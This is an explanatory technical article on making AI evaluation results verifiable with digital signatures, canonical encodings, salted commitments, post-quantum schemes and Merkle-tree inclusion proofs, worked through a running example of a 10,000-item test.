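# Digital signatures and Merkle trees for verifiable AI evaluation results

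## What a signature on an evaluation result can and cannot show

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. Somebody gives the model a set of tasks, marks its answers and publishes a score. The score is usually a pass rate, the share of tasks the model solved, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. Buyers, regulators and competitors act on these scores, but a published score alone doesn't show who produced it or whether anybody has changed it since.

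Two cryptographic tools, digital signatures and Merkle trees, address part of this problem. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can make and that anyone can check. A Merkle tree, or hash tree, condenses a long list into one short value that the list's owner can later use to prove that a particular entry was in the list. Software publishers and web browsers have relied on both for years.

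Suppose an independent evaluator tests a developer's new model on 10,000 items. The model gets 8,200 right, and the evaluator publishes the score, 82%. It keeps the questions private because published questions can end up in the next model's training data. Months later, outsiders ask about particular items, such as whether the model really gave the answer reported for question 4,711 and whether that answer counted toward the 8,200. The evaluator has to convince people who have no access to its machines and no special reason to trust it, preferably without revealing the other 9,999 items.

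The result record is the structured file that lists what the evaluator tested, the method and the score. A per-item record contains one question, the model's answer and the mark. The issuer is the party that publishes and signs the result, and a verifier is anyone outside the issuer who checks it.

### How results reach readers

Most people see a score in a developer's report, either in a table on a web page or in a PDF. The large vendors do not sign these scores. The developer can replace the file at the same address, a news site can miscopy the number, and an intruder on the web server can edit it. Readers cannot tell from the number alone that any of this has happened.

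When a result goes on a leaderboard, more people can handle it. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) reported that Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models, now lets benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule) host their own rankings. Each entry starts as a small text file in the model's repository, and the site copies it to the benchmark's page. Under the rules in Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, the file needs only the benchmark, the task and the value, say 0.82. A date, a link to the source and a cryptographic token from a run on Hugging Face's own service are optional. Anyone can propose a score for any model, though the site labels it as a community contribution while the proposal is open.

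The site keeps these files in Git, a version-control system, so readers can look up earlier values. Few will, and the owner of a Git repository can rewrite its history. Copies are even weaker evidence. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists the plain fields that a program gets when it fetches a leaderboard, including the rank, the model, the score and whether the result is verified. Anyone who republishes those fields can change any of them, including the "verified" field.

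Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, writes a log for every run with the settings, the aggregate score, and each question, answer and mark. The log is easy to alter because graders have bugs and people routinely need to correct the marks. The institute's *Log Files* describes a function that changes one item's mark and recomputes the total, keeping the old mark in the file with the editor's name and reason. This history helps honest colleagues, but it is stored in the same file as the score, so anyone who can write to the file can delete the history.

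Other standard commands go further. One mode in the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Workflow* replaces the old scores and removes the earlier results. Another command, in the institute's *inspect log*, excludes chosen items from the metrics of a finished run. Excluding 500 of the 1,800 wrong answers in the example would raise the score from 82% to 86.3% (8,200 out of 9,500).

### Four questions about a published score

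A reader who comes across the 82% may want to know four things:

- **Authorship:** who issued this result?
- **Integrity:** has anyone changed it since?
- **Completeness:** did the evaluator leave out runs or items that went badly?
- **Truth:** did this model, under the stated conditions, really give these answers, and do the marks mean what readers take them to mean?

How much each question matters depends on who is asking. The developer cares mostly about authorship and integrity. It wants customers to see that the 82% it quotes comes from an outside firm and that nobody has raised it. It also wants protection against a forged score of 62%.

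A rival company will usually accept that the evaluator issued the figure, but it doubts, with reason, that the figure is complete and true. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes developers who report only favorable subsets of tasks, benchmark authors who may collude with model makers, and teams that train on the test questions. It also points out that AI evaluations have no equivalent of the proctors and identity checks used in human exams.

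A regulator needs all four answers, and the truth of the result is the hardest to establish. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered what governments would need before they could rely on evaluations of each other's models. The main difficulties they found were making sure the right model is being tested, keeping the process secure for both sides, and having effective tests.

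A journalist often starts from a document passed on by someone else, such as a leaked table or a screenshot, and so first needs to know who produced it and whether it has been altered. The journalist may then focus on a single item, because an entire story can be about one answer to one dangerous question.

### Hash functions

All the cryptography in this field builds on the hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the digest. The usual choice, SHA-256, is a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standard that produces 256-bit (32-byte) digests. Under NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), a program first pads the file to a whole number of 512-bit blocks. It then starts from a fixed 256-bit value and mixes in the blocks one after another, using additions, shifts and logical operations. The value left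 after the last block is the digest.

People write a SHA-256 digest as 64 hexadecimal digits. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, a system for checking claims about AI agents, froze the text of their specification before they wrote the software for it, and printed its digest:

`18d10901d7760b1ab99fbeed97b2e37d704092ba217f38478bd37d01378a1b81`

Anyone who has the specification can recompute this string. Changing even one comma in the specification will almost certainly produce a different string.

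NIST's *Hash Functions* lists three properties a good hash function should have. Preimage resistance means nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a randomly chosen digest. Second-preimage resistance means that, given one file, nobody can feasibly find another with the same digest. Collision resistance means nobody can feasibly find any two different files that share a digest.

Second-preimage resistance and collision resistance guard against different attackers. An intruder who wants to replace the evaluator's published log with an altered one must find an altered log that has the same digest as the original. For SHA-256, that takes about 2²⁵⁶⁻ᴸ attempts, where L is the base-2 logarithm of the number of blocks in the file. With 10,000 per-item records of about 800 bytes each, the log is 8 megabytes long and has about 2¹⁷ blocks, so the intruder needs around 2²³⁹ attempts.

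The evaluator itself would find this easier, because it writes both files. Before publishing anything, it could prepare many versions each of a log with 8,200 correct answers and a log with 8,900, differing only in their spacing, and look for a version of each with the same SHA-256 digest. With 2¹²⁸ versions of each log there are 2²⁵⁶ pairs, enough to expect one match. That is why the collision strength of SHA-256 is 128 bits, half the length of its digest. Such a search is still far beyond any computer's capacity. The older SHA-1 has a collision strength below 80 bits, and NIST disallowed it for digital signatures at the end of 2013.

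A digest on its own only lets a reader check that two files are the same. If the evaluator posts its log and the digest on the same web page, an intruder who replaces the log will replace the digest too.

### Key pairs and signatures

A signature ties the digest to somebody's key. The issuer generates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it can give to everyone because nobody can feasibly work out the private key from it. To sign a result record *m*, the issuer's software computes the digest of *m* and combines it with the private key to produce the signature *s*. (EdDSA, a common scheme, takes in the whole record and does the hashing itself.) A verifier's software takes *m*, *s* and the public key and returns "valid" or "invalid". If somebody has changed 8,200 to 8,300 in the record, the digest is different and the check fails. The verifier doesn't need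 a secret or any contact with the issuer.

All of this depends on unforgeability. Under the common definition, given in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025), an attacker who already has several messages with valid signatures under one public key still cannot feasibly make a valid signature for a new message. In the full version, this holds even if the attacker chose the signed messages. So the evaluator can sign hundreds of results, including some for clients it does not trust, without helping anyone forge a new one.

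A signature is unforgeable only as long as the private key stays secret and the underlying mathematical problem stays hard to solve. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) approves three schemes, RSA, ECDSA and EdDSA, but warns that they are not expected to resist attacks by a large quantum computer. In August 2024 the US government approved two more, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, which NIST's *Digital Signatures* describes as designed to resist such attacks.

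The choice of signature scheme has become more pressing. On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive government systems to move faster to post-quantum schemes and to inventory the digital signatures they depend on, as MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reported. Someone may well want to check the 82% in 2032, so an evaluator that starts signing now has good reason to use a post-quantum scheme.

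### Where the signature stops

According to NIST, a signature provides assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information (authorship) and that nobody modified it afterwards (integrity). Both assurances need some care to interpret.

Verifying the signature shows that the holder of a particular private key signed the record, but it doesn't show that the key belongs to the evaluator. As NIST points out, anyone can make a key pair, sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States.

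A signature can reveal changes made after signing by a republisher or an intruder, since neither has the private key. The evaluator does have the key, so it could later alter its record and sign the new version, and readers' software would report a valid signature. But a reader who had kept the old signed version could prove to others that the evaluator signed both, which screenshots of the two versions could not prove.

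A signature cannot show that the reported results are complete. An evaluator could run the test with five different sets of instructions to the model and sign only the best result. That record would be authentic and unaltered, even though it leaves out the other four. Zhu and Chang therefore treat whether records are intact separately from whether they are complete.

A valid signature does not show that a result is true. The evaluator could have invented the log, tested a different model from the one on sale, or used a grader that accepts wrong answers, and the signature would still verify. A true figure can also mislead. Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar (2026), in *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)*, give the example of an agent that scores 97% if one success in three attempts is enough, and about 34% if all three attempts must succeed. A 70% chance of success on each independent attempt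 produces both figures (1 − 0.3³ and 0.7³), and an issuer could honestly sign either.

To find out whether an evaluation worked as intended, someone has to study what happened in it. Patey, Allaire and colleagues (2026), whose group includes staff from the British and American government AI institutes, propose a standard way to analyze logs for this purpose. A signature helps somewhat by letting two analysts who disagree confirm they are reading the same log.

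### Commitments

On the day it publishes the 82%, the evaluator in the example also wants to fix all 10,000 per-item records, so that nobody can later accuse it of making up an answer, while keeping the questions private. A signature on the total does not do this. The evaluator can instead use a commitment, a published value that fixes some data without revealing it. Later it can "open" the commitment by releasing the data for others to compare with the published value. Balan and colleagues say a commitment should be binding, meaning that nobody can open it to a different value, and hiding, meaning that the published value reveals nothing about the data.

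A plain digest is binding because the hash function is collision resistant, but it is often not hiding. Preimage resistance helps little, because it concerns digests chosen at random, and test data are not random. If the evaluator publishes the digest of the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, anyone can hash A, B, C and D and see which one matches. The total score can be recovered the same way, since a laptop can hash all 10,001 possible scores in a fraction of a second.

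The remedy is a salt, a string of secret random bytes that the evaluator hashes together with the value:

commitment = SHA-256(salt ‖ value)

The sign ‖ means concatenation. With a 32-byte salt, a guesser would face 2²⁵⁶ possible salts for every candidate answer. To open the commitment, the evaluator releases the salt and the value, and the verifier recomputes the digest. Each item needs its own salt, because opening one item would otherwise expose all the others to guessing. Zhu and Chang faced the problem of guessable values in simulated sales, where a buyer's maximum price is easy to guess. They use a keyed variant of SHA-256 with a fresh 32-byte secret for each commitment.

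Researchers already use digests as simple commitments, with varying care. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) lists test protocols whose digests the researchers recorded before any result existed. To their credit, they included tests that found nothing and one that had not yet run. But most entries show only the first 8 or 16 of the digest's 64 digits. Eight digits are only 32 bits, so somebody who wanted the freedom to switch protocols later could write about 65,000 harmless variants of each of two texts and expect to find a matching pair. A laptop could do this in moments. A digest cut that short does little to bind someone who means to cheat, though there is no reason to suspect that anyone did so here.

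Full digests also have limits. *A Frozen 12B Beats Frontier Models on Verified Work* (2026) claims 100% accuracy and publishes SHA-256 digests for all 41 supporting result files. The files are available only under a non-disclosure agreement, and the report deliberately omits the method. Someone who obtains a file can confirm that it matches its listed digest, but for everyone else the digests are no evidence that the accuracy figure is right.

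## Signing the result record

A signature covers only the bytes of the result record. If an evaluator signs a file that contains only a model's name and "82%", someone can later present it as the result for a newer model with the same name, or for an easier version of the test, and the signature will still verify. So the evaluator has to decide what goes into the record before dealing with keys.

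### What the record should contain

For the running example, a short record in JSON, the usual text format for structured data, might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "eval-result/v1",
  "model": "acme-large-2026-09-14",
  "test_set_sha256": "7c1f…e09a",
  "software": "evalkit 2.4.1",
  "prompts_sha256": "b35d…4f12",
  "sampling": {"temperature": "0.7", "attempts_per_item": 1,
               "max_output_tokens": 4096},
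  "scorer": "exact-match 1.3",
  "counts": {"items": 10000, "correct": 8200,
             "incorrect": 1800, "excluded": 0},
  "merkle_root": "e2a8…7b60",
  "finished": "2026-10-02T16:40:00Z"
}
```

The names and digests are fictitious, and a real record would need all 64 digits of each digest.

| Field | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Model identifier | The developer updates the model under the same name, and the old score seems to describe the new model. |
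| Test-set digest | The issuer drops or rewrites questions, and readers compare two scores from different tests. |
| Software version | A bug fix changes the scores, and nobody can tell which version produced this one. |
| Prompts and sampling settings | The issuer allows three attempts per question and lets readers assume one. |
| Scorer | A lenient grader accepts answers that a strict one would reject. |
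| Integer counts | Readers cannot tell 8,200 out of 10,000 from 41 out of 50, which is also 82%. |
| Merkle root | The signature fixes the total but none of the 10,000 answers behind it. |
| Date | An old score passes for a current one. |

Some of these fields are weaker evidence than they appear to be. The issuer can record a digest of a downloadable model's weight files, but an outside evaluator who tests a model through a company's interface never sees the weights and can only record the version name it was given. The date is also only the issuer's claim unless an independent party timestamps the record. If the scorer is a language model, the record also needs that model's version and grading prompt.

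An issuer that removes 500 wrong answers to raise the score must either report 500 in the `excluded` count or sign a false number, and a signed false number is easy to hold against the issuer later.

Abak (2026) made similar choices in *AIREP*, an experimental protocol for signed records of decisions about a running AI system, such as whether to release or block an output. Its companion profile for evaluation results has fields for the evaluator, the model, the kind of access, the configuration and digests of the supporting files. A test with the status "not run" can never become a pass. Abak also wrote an exporter for LightEval, Hugging Face's testing software. A person has to supply facts such as the evaluator's independence in a separate file, because no program can work them out from the results. Every AIREP record also lists what it does not cover, which seems worth copying.

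### Same meaning, different bytes

Once the contents are settled, the issuer has to turn them into bytes, and JSON allows many ways of doing that. Any program that reads JSON will treat these two lines as the same data:

```
{"correct":8200,"items":10000}
{ "items": 10000, "correct": 8200 }
```

Their digests have nothing in common. The smallest possible example is an empty JSON object, which is just two characters, `{}`. Its SHA-256 digest is

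`44136fa355b3678a1146ad16f7e8649e94fb4fc21fe77e8310c060f61caaff8a`

Many text editors add an invisible line break at the end of a file. With that one extra byte the digest becomes

`ca3d163bab055381827226140568f3bef7eaac187cebd76878e0b63e9e442356`

Databases and web software often reorder fields and change spacing, so a record that no one has tampered with can fail its signature check after a routine copy. Two remedies are common.

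One is canonical JSON, defined in RFC 8785, an internet specification from 2020. Before signing or checking a record, the software rewrites it in a single agreed form. It sorts the fields by name, removes the spaces and line breaks between them, and writes each string and number in one fixed way. The second line above then becomes identical to the first. The record stays readable, and its signature stays valid however many databases it passes through, as long as they preserve the data.

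The other remedy is to sign the exact bytes and carry them around unchanged. The Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE) does this. The issuer's software encodes the record in Base64, which represents arbitrary bytes as plain letters and digits, and puts it in a small wrapper:

```json
{
  "payloadType": "application/vnd.example.result+json",
  "payload": "eyJjb3JyZWN0Ijo4MjAwLCJpdGVtcyI6MTAwMDB9",
  "signatures": [{"keyid": "…", "sig": "…"}]
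}
```

The signature covers the payload type as well as the record. DSSE's encoding rule joins them, with the length of each in bytes:

```
DSSEv1 35 application/vnd.example.result+json 30 {"correct":8200,"items":10000}
```

The lengths mark exactly where the type ends and the record begins, so nobody can move characters from one to the other without invalidating the signature.

Canonical JSON has a weakness that DSSE avoids: the verifier's software must parse an untrusted file before it can check the signature. An intruder can exploit this without breaking any cryptography by changing the signed record to `{"correct":8900,"correct":8200,"items":10000}`. When a name is repeated, some JSON parsers keep the first value and others keep the last. A verifier that keeps the last value rebuilds the original record and reports a valid signature, while a website that keeps the first value displays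 8,900.

Abak's protocol, which uses canonical JSON, prevents this by rejecting repeated names before the parser can discard one of them. It also rejects an invisible marker that some programs put at the start of a text file. It does not unify different encodings of the same accented letter, so a model name with an "é" can produce two digests, depending on how somebody typed it.

With DSSE, the repeated name would change the signed bytes, so the signature check would fail. However, people can't read the payload without decoding it, and anyone who unpacks the record and throws away the original bytes can no longer verify it. DSSE looks like the safer choice for a result that the issuer publishes once and others copy. An issuer can still put canonical JSON inside the envelope.

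### Numbers

Signing a rounded percentage causes problems even if the bytes don't change. Any count from 8,150 to 8,249 out of 10,000 rounds to 82%, so a signature on "82%" is compatible with a hundred different results. Programs also round differently. Python's standard function rounds 82.5 to 82, while JavaScript's rounds it to 83.

More decimal places don't fully solve this, because computers usually store fractions as binary floating-point numbers, which only approximate most decimals. The stored value of 0.82, for example, is about 0.81999999999999995. The accumulated error depends on the order of the arithmetic. Adding partial marks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in that order gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding them in reverse gives 0.6. A verifier who recomputes an average from the per-item records could therefore get a different last digit than an honest evaluator did, and so a different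 digest.

Canonical JSON writes 0.82, 0.820 and 8.2e-1 the same way, but two values that differ in the last digit stay different. It also treats every number as floating-point, so whole numbers above 2⁵³ can change. For example, a random seed of 9007199254740993 becomes 9007199254740992.

The simple fix is to sign whole-number counts and let readers do the division. The example record stores the temperature as the text "0.7" for the same reason, and long seeds should also be stored as text.

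### How Ed25519 makes and checks a signature

Ed25519, defined in RFC 8032, is the best-known version of EdDSA. It works with points on a fixed curve. Adding two points gives another point on the curve, and [n]B means the sum of n copies of a standard starting point B. These multiples repeat after q steps, where q is a prime slightly larger than 2²⁵². Computing [n]B from n is fast, but recovering n from [n]B is the discrete logarithm problem. The best published methods for ordinary computers need roughly 2¹²⁶ steps to solve it on this curve.

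In what follows M is the message, for instance the DSSE line above, and ‖ again means concatenation.

1. To make a key pair, the issuer's software picks 32 random bytes and hashes them with SHA-512, a relative of SHA-256 with 64-byte digests. It sets a few bits of the first half to fixed values and reads that half as a secret number a. It keeps the second half as a secret prefix. The public key is the point A = [a]B, which takes 32 bytes.
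2. To sign M, it computes a one-time number r = SHA-512(prefix ‖ M) mod q and the point R = [r]B.
3. It computes c = SHA-512(R ‖ A ‖ M) mod q, which ties the signature to this message and this key.
4. It computes S = (r + c·a) mod q. The signature is R followed by S, 64 bytes in all.

The verifier has M, A, R and S. Its software checks that S is smaller than q, recomputes c and tests the equation

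[8][S]B = [8]R + [8][c]A

For an honest signature, the two sides agree because [S]B = [r + c·a]B = [r]B + [c][a]B = R + [c]A. In a toy example with q = 13, a = 5, r = 7 and c = 3, S = 7 + 3·5 = 22, which is 9 modulo 13. The verifier compares 9 copies of B with 7 + 3·5 = 22 copies, which also reduces to 9 modulo 13.

If an intruder changes 8,200 to 8,300 in M, c changes and the old S no longer satisfies the equation. Computing a new S requires the secret number a. Picking S and c first and solving the equation for R will almost certainly fail too, because c is a hash that includes R, and the new R will give a different c.

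The one-time number r needs as much protection as a. If the software used the same r for two different messages, anyone could subtract the two signatures and compute a = (S₁ − S₂)/(c₁ − c₂) mod q. Ed25519 avoids this by deriving r from the message, so signing doesn't depend on a good random number generator.

The factor 8 cancels the effect of a few unusual points on the curve. RFC 8032 also allows software to check the equation without it. Both checks accept honest signatures, but a dishonest signer can construct a signature that passes with the factor and fails without it. People who plan to verify each other's results should agree on which check to use.

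### Labels, and who chooses the algorithm

An evaluator will probably use its key for more than results. Suppose it also issues receipts by signing the digest of any file a client sends. A client could send a made-up result record showing 89% and present the receipt as the evaluator's signature on that result. The signature would verify because the evaluator did make it.

Domain separation prevents this. The signer puts a label for the purpose in front of the data before hashing or signing, so that a signature for one purpose never fits another. The payload type in DSSE has this role. Abak's protocol uses labels twice. For a record of the type "decision", the software first removes the record's own digest and signature fields, since they can't contain themselves, and then computes

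digest = SHA-256("AIREP/0.2/hash/decision" ‖ newline ‖ canonical JSON of the rest)

It writes this digest as text, with "sha256:" in front, and signs

"AIREP/0.2/sig/decision" ‖ newline ‖ "ed25519" ‖ newline ‖ digest text

The protocol's version and the record's type determine the label, and a verifier may not try other labels if the check fails. *MathLedger* (Abdullah, 2026), a prototype ledger for machine-checked reasoning, uses a simpler scheme that puts the prefix "EPOCH:" before two 32-byte digests. Because both digests have a fixed length, the boundary between them is always clear.

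The name "ed25519" in the signed text matters because signature files usually carry an algorithm label too, and a careless verifier will use whatever algorithm the label names. Some libraries for JSON Web Tokens, a common format for signed login data, once accepted tokens labelled "none" without checking any signature. Others expected RSA signatures but would switch to HMAC, which uses one shared secret to make and check tags, if an attacker changed the label. The attacker could then forge a tag by using the RSA public key, which anyone can obtain, as the shared secret.

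In Abak's design, the algorithm label in the file is only informational. The verifier takes the algorithm and public key from its own settings, builds the signed text with that algorithm's name, and runs a single check. A wrong label can trigger a warning but never changes which check runs. An earlier version of the protocol accepted HMAC at its middle assurance level, which was a poor fit for public records because anyone who can check an HMAC tag can also forge one.

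There is some evidence that this level of detail is necessary. When Emek Can Doğru, a developer outside the project, wrote software for the earlier version, he found more than one reasonable reading of which bytes to sign, and the existing verifiers rejected the alternatives. The current version specifies exactly which bytes to sign. Another outsider, Joel Hillier, wrote a verifier for it that reproduced all six fixed cryptographic test values. Abak acknowledges that nobody has yet tested an outside producer together with an outside verifier on the same version.

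### Why an altered record fails

Many systems hash the record first and sign only the digest. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) formalizes the short argument that this is safe. In Kao's scheme, software splits the description of an event, such as a call to a model, into k parts, hashes each part, and signs the list of k digests. The signed list is the same size however long the description is.

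He defines tamper detection as a game. The attacker gets the public key and can request valid signatures for as many events as it likes. It wins if it produces an event it never asked about, together with evidence that the verifier accepts. Kao proves that

P(attacker wins) ≤ k · P(collision) + P(forgery)

where the terms on the right are the chances that a comparable attacker finds two inputs with the same digest, or forges a signature.

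A result record with a single digest is the case k = 1. Suppose an intruder publishes an altered version with 8,900 correct answers and it verifies. If its digest matches one the evaluator has signed, the intruder has two different records with the same digest, which is a collision. Otherwise, the intruder has a valid signature on a digest the evaluator never signed, which is a forgery. An intruder who can produce neither therefore cannot alter the record unnoticed.

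Kao's other main definition, evidence binding, concerns a single piece of evidence that verifies for two different events. The proof again shows that such evidence would yield a collision, and it doesn't assume the private key is secret. So even the evaluator can't make one signature valid for both 8,200 and 8,900, although it can sign a separate record for each.

The proofs assume that two different events differ in at least one of the parts that the software hashes. If the record leaves out the number of attempts per question, a run with one attempt and a run with three can produce the same bytes, and one signature is then valid for both without a hash collision. The same happens when the record rounds both 8,200 and 8,230 to "82%". The repeated-name trick also gets around the proofs, because the program that checks the signature and the program that displays the result read different data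 from the same file.

Kao also writes that valid evidence "can only originate from honest executions". That claim goes further than his theorem, which covers only attackers who don't have the key.

Kao's prototype gives a rough idea of how long signing takes. It uses a 256-bit hash and a signature scheme from the same family as Ed25519. On one processor thread, it produced a signed item in 28.4 microseconds, or about 35,000 per second. With 16 cores it reached 280,000 per second, eight times the single-thread rate, though Kao calls the scaling "near-linear". At the single-thread rate, signing all 10,000 per-item records separately would take about 0.3 seconds. The events were synthetic, so real logs could be slower.

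Kao reports that a million items take "a few gigabytes" of storage, including what he describes as minimal metadata. Twelve 32-byte digests and a 64-byte signature add up to 448 bytes per item, so a million items should take about 0.45 gigabytes. He does not explain the difference.

### Choosing a post-quantum scheme

NIST's two post-quantum schemes, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, need far more space than Ed25519. The number in each ML-DSA name indicates the parameter set, and larger numbers mean more security. In SLH-DSA names, the number is the security level in bits, "s" means small signatures, and "f" means fast signing.

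| Scheme | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Security rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 | 64 | Discrete logarithms on a curve |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | Lattice problems |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 | Lattice problems |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | Lattice problems |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 | Hash functions |
| SLH-DSA-128f | 32 | 17,088 | Hash functions |
| SLH-DSA-256s | 64 | 29,792 | Hash functions |

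Signature size matters little for a single result record, since even a 30-kilobyte signature is smaller than a typical image on a web page. It matters more if the evaluator signs every item. Ten thousand Ed25519 signatures take 640 kilobytes, but the same number of ML-DSA-87 signatures take 46 megabytes, nearly six times the size of the 8-megabyte log. That is a good reason to sign a single Merkle root instead.

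The weaknesses announced on December 5, 2026 have made the choice of signature scheme more urgent but not much clearer. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) located them in the underlying mathematics, so fixing one program would not remove them. The companies say NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected because they rely on different mathematics. They are withholding their methods and plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

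Since the companies named no algorithms, people have tried to work out which ones are affected from the National Security Agency's advice of December 2. The agency's list of algorithms that operators should look for in their systems includes EdDSA and several other curve-based methods but not RSA. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) concluded from this list that 256-bit curves, including the one behind Ed25519, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought.

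Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less confident in interpreting the same list, because the agency's older guidance already specified RSA and a larger curve. The list could therefore look the same with or without a new attack. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the agency does not describe the listed algorithms as broken or weakened, and that none of them is approved for US national security systems. The public evidence does not settle whether Ed25519 is affected.

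The official advice doesn't depend on the answer. The NSA (2026) asked operators of national security systems to switch faster, inventory their signatures, and make sure their equipment can change algorithms later. According to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*, the agency's rules require ML-DSA-87 for signatures, and it wants organizations to re-sign existing software with the new algorithms. Matishak and Martin reported that an executive order from June 2026 set a 2031 deadline for signatures on the US government's most important systems. Britain's cybersecurity agency has kept its target of January 1, 2031 for the highest-priority work, according to Hurst.

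An AI evaluator is under no such obligation, but it signs few records and can easily handle large signatures, so it has little reason to wait. It should use the finished standards, because newer schemes can fail quickly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack, found with an AI model in July, that significantly weakens HAWK, a candidate post-quantum signature scheme not yet in use. iTnews reported that a panel of cryptographers reviewed Anthropic's recent theoretical results on lattices and found that the attack fell far short of breaking NIST's standards. The panel still advised using the highest security levels. An evaluator that would rather not depend on lattices can choose SLH-DSA, which relies only on hash functions.

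During the changeover, an issuer may want to sign each record twice, once with Ed25519 for readers with older software and once with ML-DSA-87. A DSSE envelope can hold both signatures. Abak's protocol currently allows only Ed25519, so it would need a new entry in its list of algorithms.

Signing a record with both Ed25519 and ML-DSA protects a reader only if the reader's software requires the ML-DSA signature. If it accepts either one alone, an attacker who can forge Ed25519 signatures can delete the ML-DSA signature, change the score and sign the record again with Ed25519. Hurst makes the same point about web certificates, where adding a new trusted key doesn't protect a program that still trusts the old one. Verifiers will eventually have to stop accepting Ed25519 on new records, and issuers will have to renew the signatures on old results that people still rely on.

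## Merkle trees: checking single items in a large result set

With a Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, the signed record can fix all 10,000 answers as well as the total, and readers can check the log one item at a time. They check each item against the tree's root, the field `merkle_root` in the example record, which covers the whole 8-megabyte log. If the record held a plain digest of the log instead, a reader who wanted to check question 4,711 would need the entire log, including the other 9,999 private questions.

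### Building the tree

Some ways of building such a tree are unsafe. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162) gives a careful set of rules. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling wrote it for public logs of web certificates, but they note that the mechanism works for any kind of data.

The issuer's software hashes each record, then hashes the results together in pairs until one digest is left, the Merkle root:

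```
leaf = H(0x00 ‖ record)
node = H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)
```

H is SHA-256 here. The single bytes 0x00 and 0x01 mark the input as a record or as a pair of digests.

Pairing only works out evenly if the number of items is a power of two. For other sizes, the software splits the list at the largest power of two smaller than its length, builds a tree over each part by the same rule, and joins the two. Five items split into four and one. Seven split into four and three, and the three split into two and one. The number of items therefore determines the shape of the tree. (The rule also makes it easy to prove that a longer tree extends a shorter one, which matters for public logs.)

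For five per-item records, the calculation is

```
L1 = H(0x00 ‖ record 1)   ...   L5 = H(0x00 ‖ record 5)

N12   = H(0x01 ‖ L1 ‖ L2)
N34   = H(0x01 ‖ L3 ‖ L4)
N1234 = H(0x01 ‖ N12 ‖ N34)
root  = H(0x01 ‖ N1234 ‖ L5)
```

and the tree looks like this:

```
              root
             /    \
         N1234     L5
        /     \
     N12       N34
    /   \     /   \
   L1   L2   L3   L4
```

If somebody changes record 3, then L3, N34, N1234 and the root all change. The other digests stay the same.

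### Checking one item

Suppose the evaluator has signed this root and a journalist asks about item 3. The evaluator sends record 3 and an inclusion proof, which lists the digests that the journalist needs but can't compute from the record: L4, N12 and L5. The journalist's software then computes the digests from record 3 up to the root.

1. It hashes the record to get L3.
2. It computes N34 = H(0x01 ‖ L3 ‖ L4).
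3. It computes N1234 = H(0x01 ‖ N12 ‖ N34).
4. It computes H(0x01 ‖ N1234 ‖ L5) and compares the result with the signed root.

The item's position, third of five, determines whether each digest goes on the left or the right, so the evaluator cannot choose the order. Item 5 is higher in the tree, so its proof is the single digest N1234.

If the evaluator sends an altered record 3, L3 changes. The evaluator could then reach the same root only by finding a SHA-256 collision at some step on the way up.

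The tree splits the 10,000 items of the running example into groups of 8,192 and 1,808. Question 4,711 is in the larger group, and its proof has 14 digests, or 448 bytes. The first 13 digests cover 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 4,096 other records, and the last covers the 1,808 in the smaller group. Together they cover all 9,999 other records, but the proof contains none of their text.

*Merkle Tree Certificates*, a draft internet standard (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), gives a formula for the exact length of each proof in an uneven tree. With 10,000 items, the proof is 14 digests long for each of the first 8,192 items, 12 for each of the next 1,792 and eight for each of the last 16. Proof length grows very slowly with the size of the test, and for a million items it is at most 20 digests, or 640 bytes. Building the tree also takes little computation, with 19,999 hash computations for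 10,000 items.

### Lists, chains and separate signatures

Instead of using a tree, an evaluator could sign a plain list of all 10,000 record digests, sign the last link of a hash chain, or sign every record separately. In a hash chain, each link is the hash of the previous link and the next record's digest. The table compares what a reader needs, besides the record itself, to check one item out of 10,000.

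| Method | Data for one item | Work for one item | What it reveals about other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle tree with signed root | Up to 448 bytes and one signature | Up to 15 hashes, one signature check | Up to 14 digests, usually including one neighbor's leaf |
| Signed list of digests | 320,000 bytes and one signature | Hashing the record and the list, one signature check | The digest of every item |
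| Hash chain with signed end | Up to 320,000 bytes and one signature (169,280 bytes for item 4,711) | Up to about 10,000 hashes, one signature check | The digest of every later item |
| One signature per item | One signature: 64 bytes with Ed25519, 4,627 with ML-DSA-87 | One hash of the record, one signature check | Nothing |

A signed root fixes all 10,000 records at once, while separate signatures don't tie the items together. With separate signatures, the evaluator could sign a second version of item 4,711 next year, or never sign the 500 most embarrassing items, and each signature would still be valid. Separate signatures do have two advantages over inclusion proofs. An Ed25519 signature is a seventh of the size, and it reveals nothing about neighboring items.

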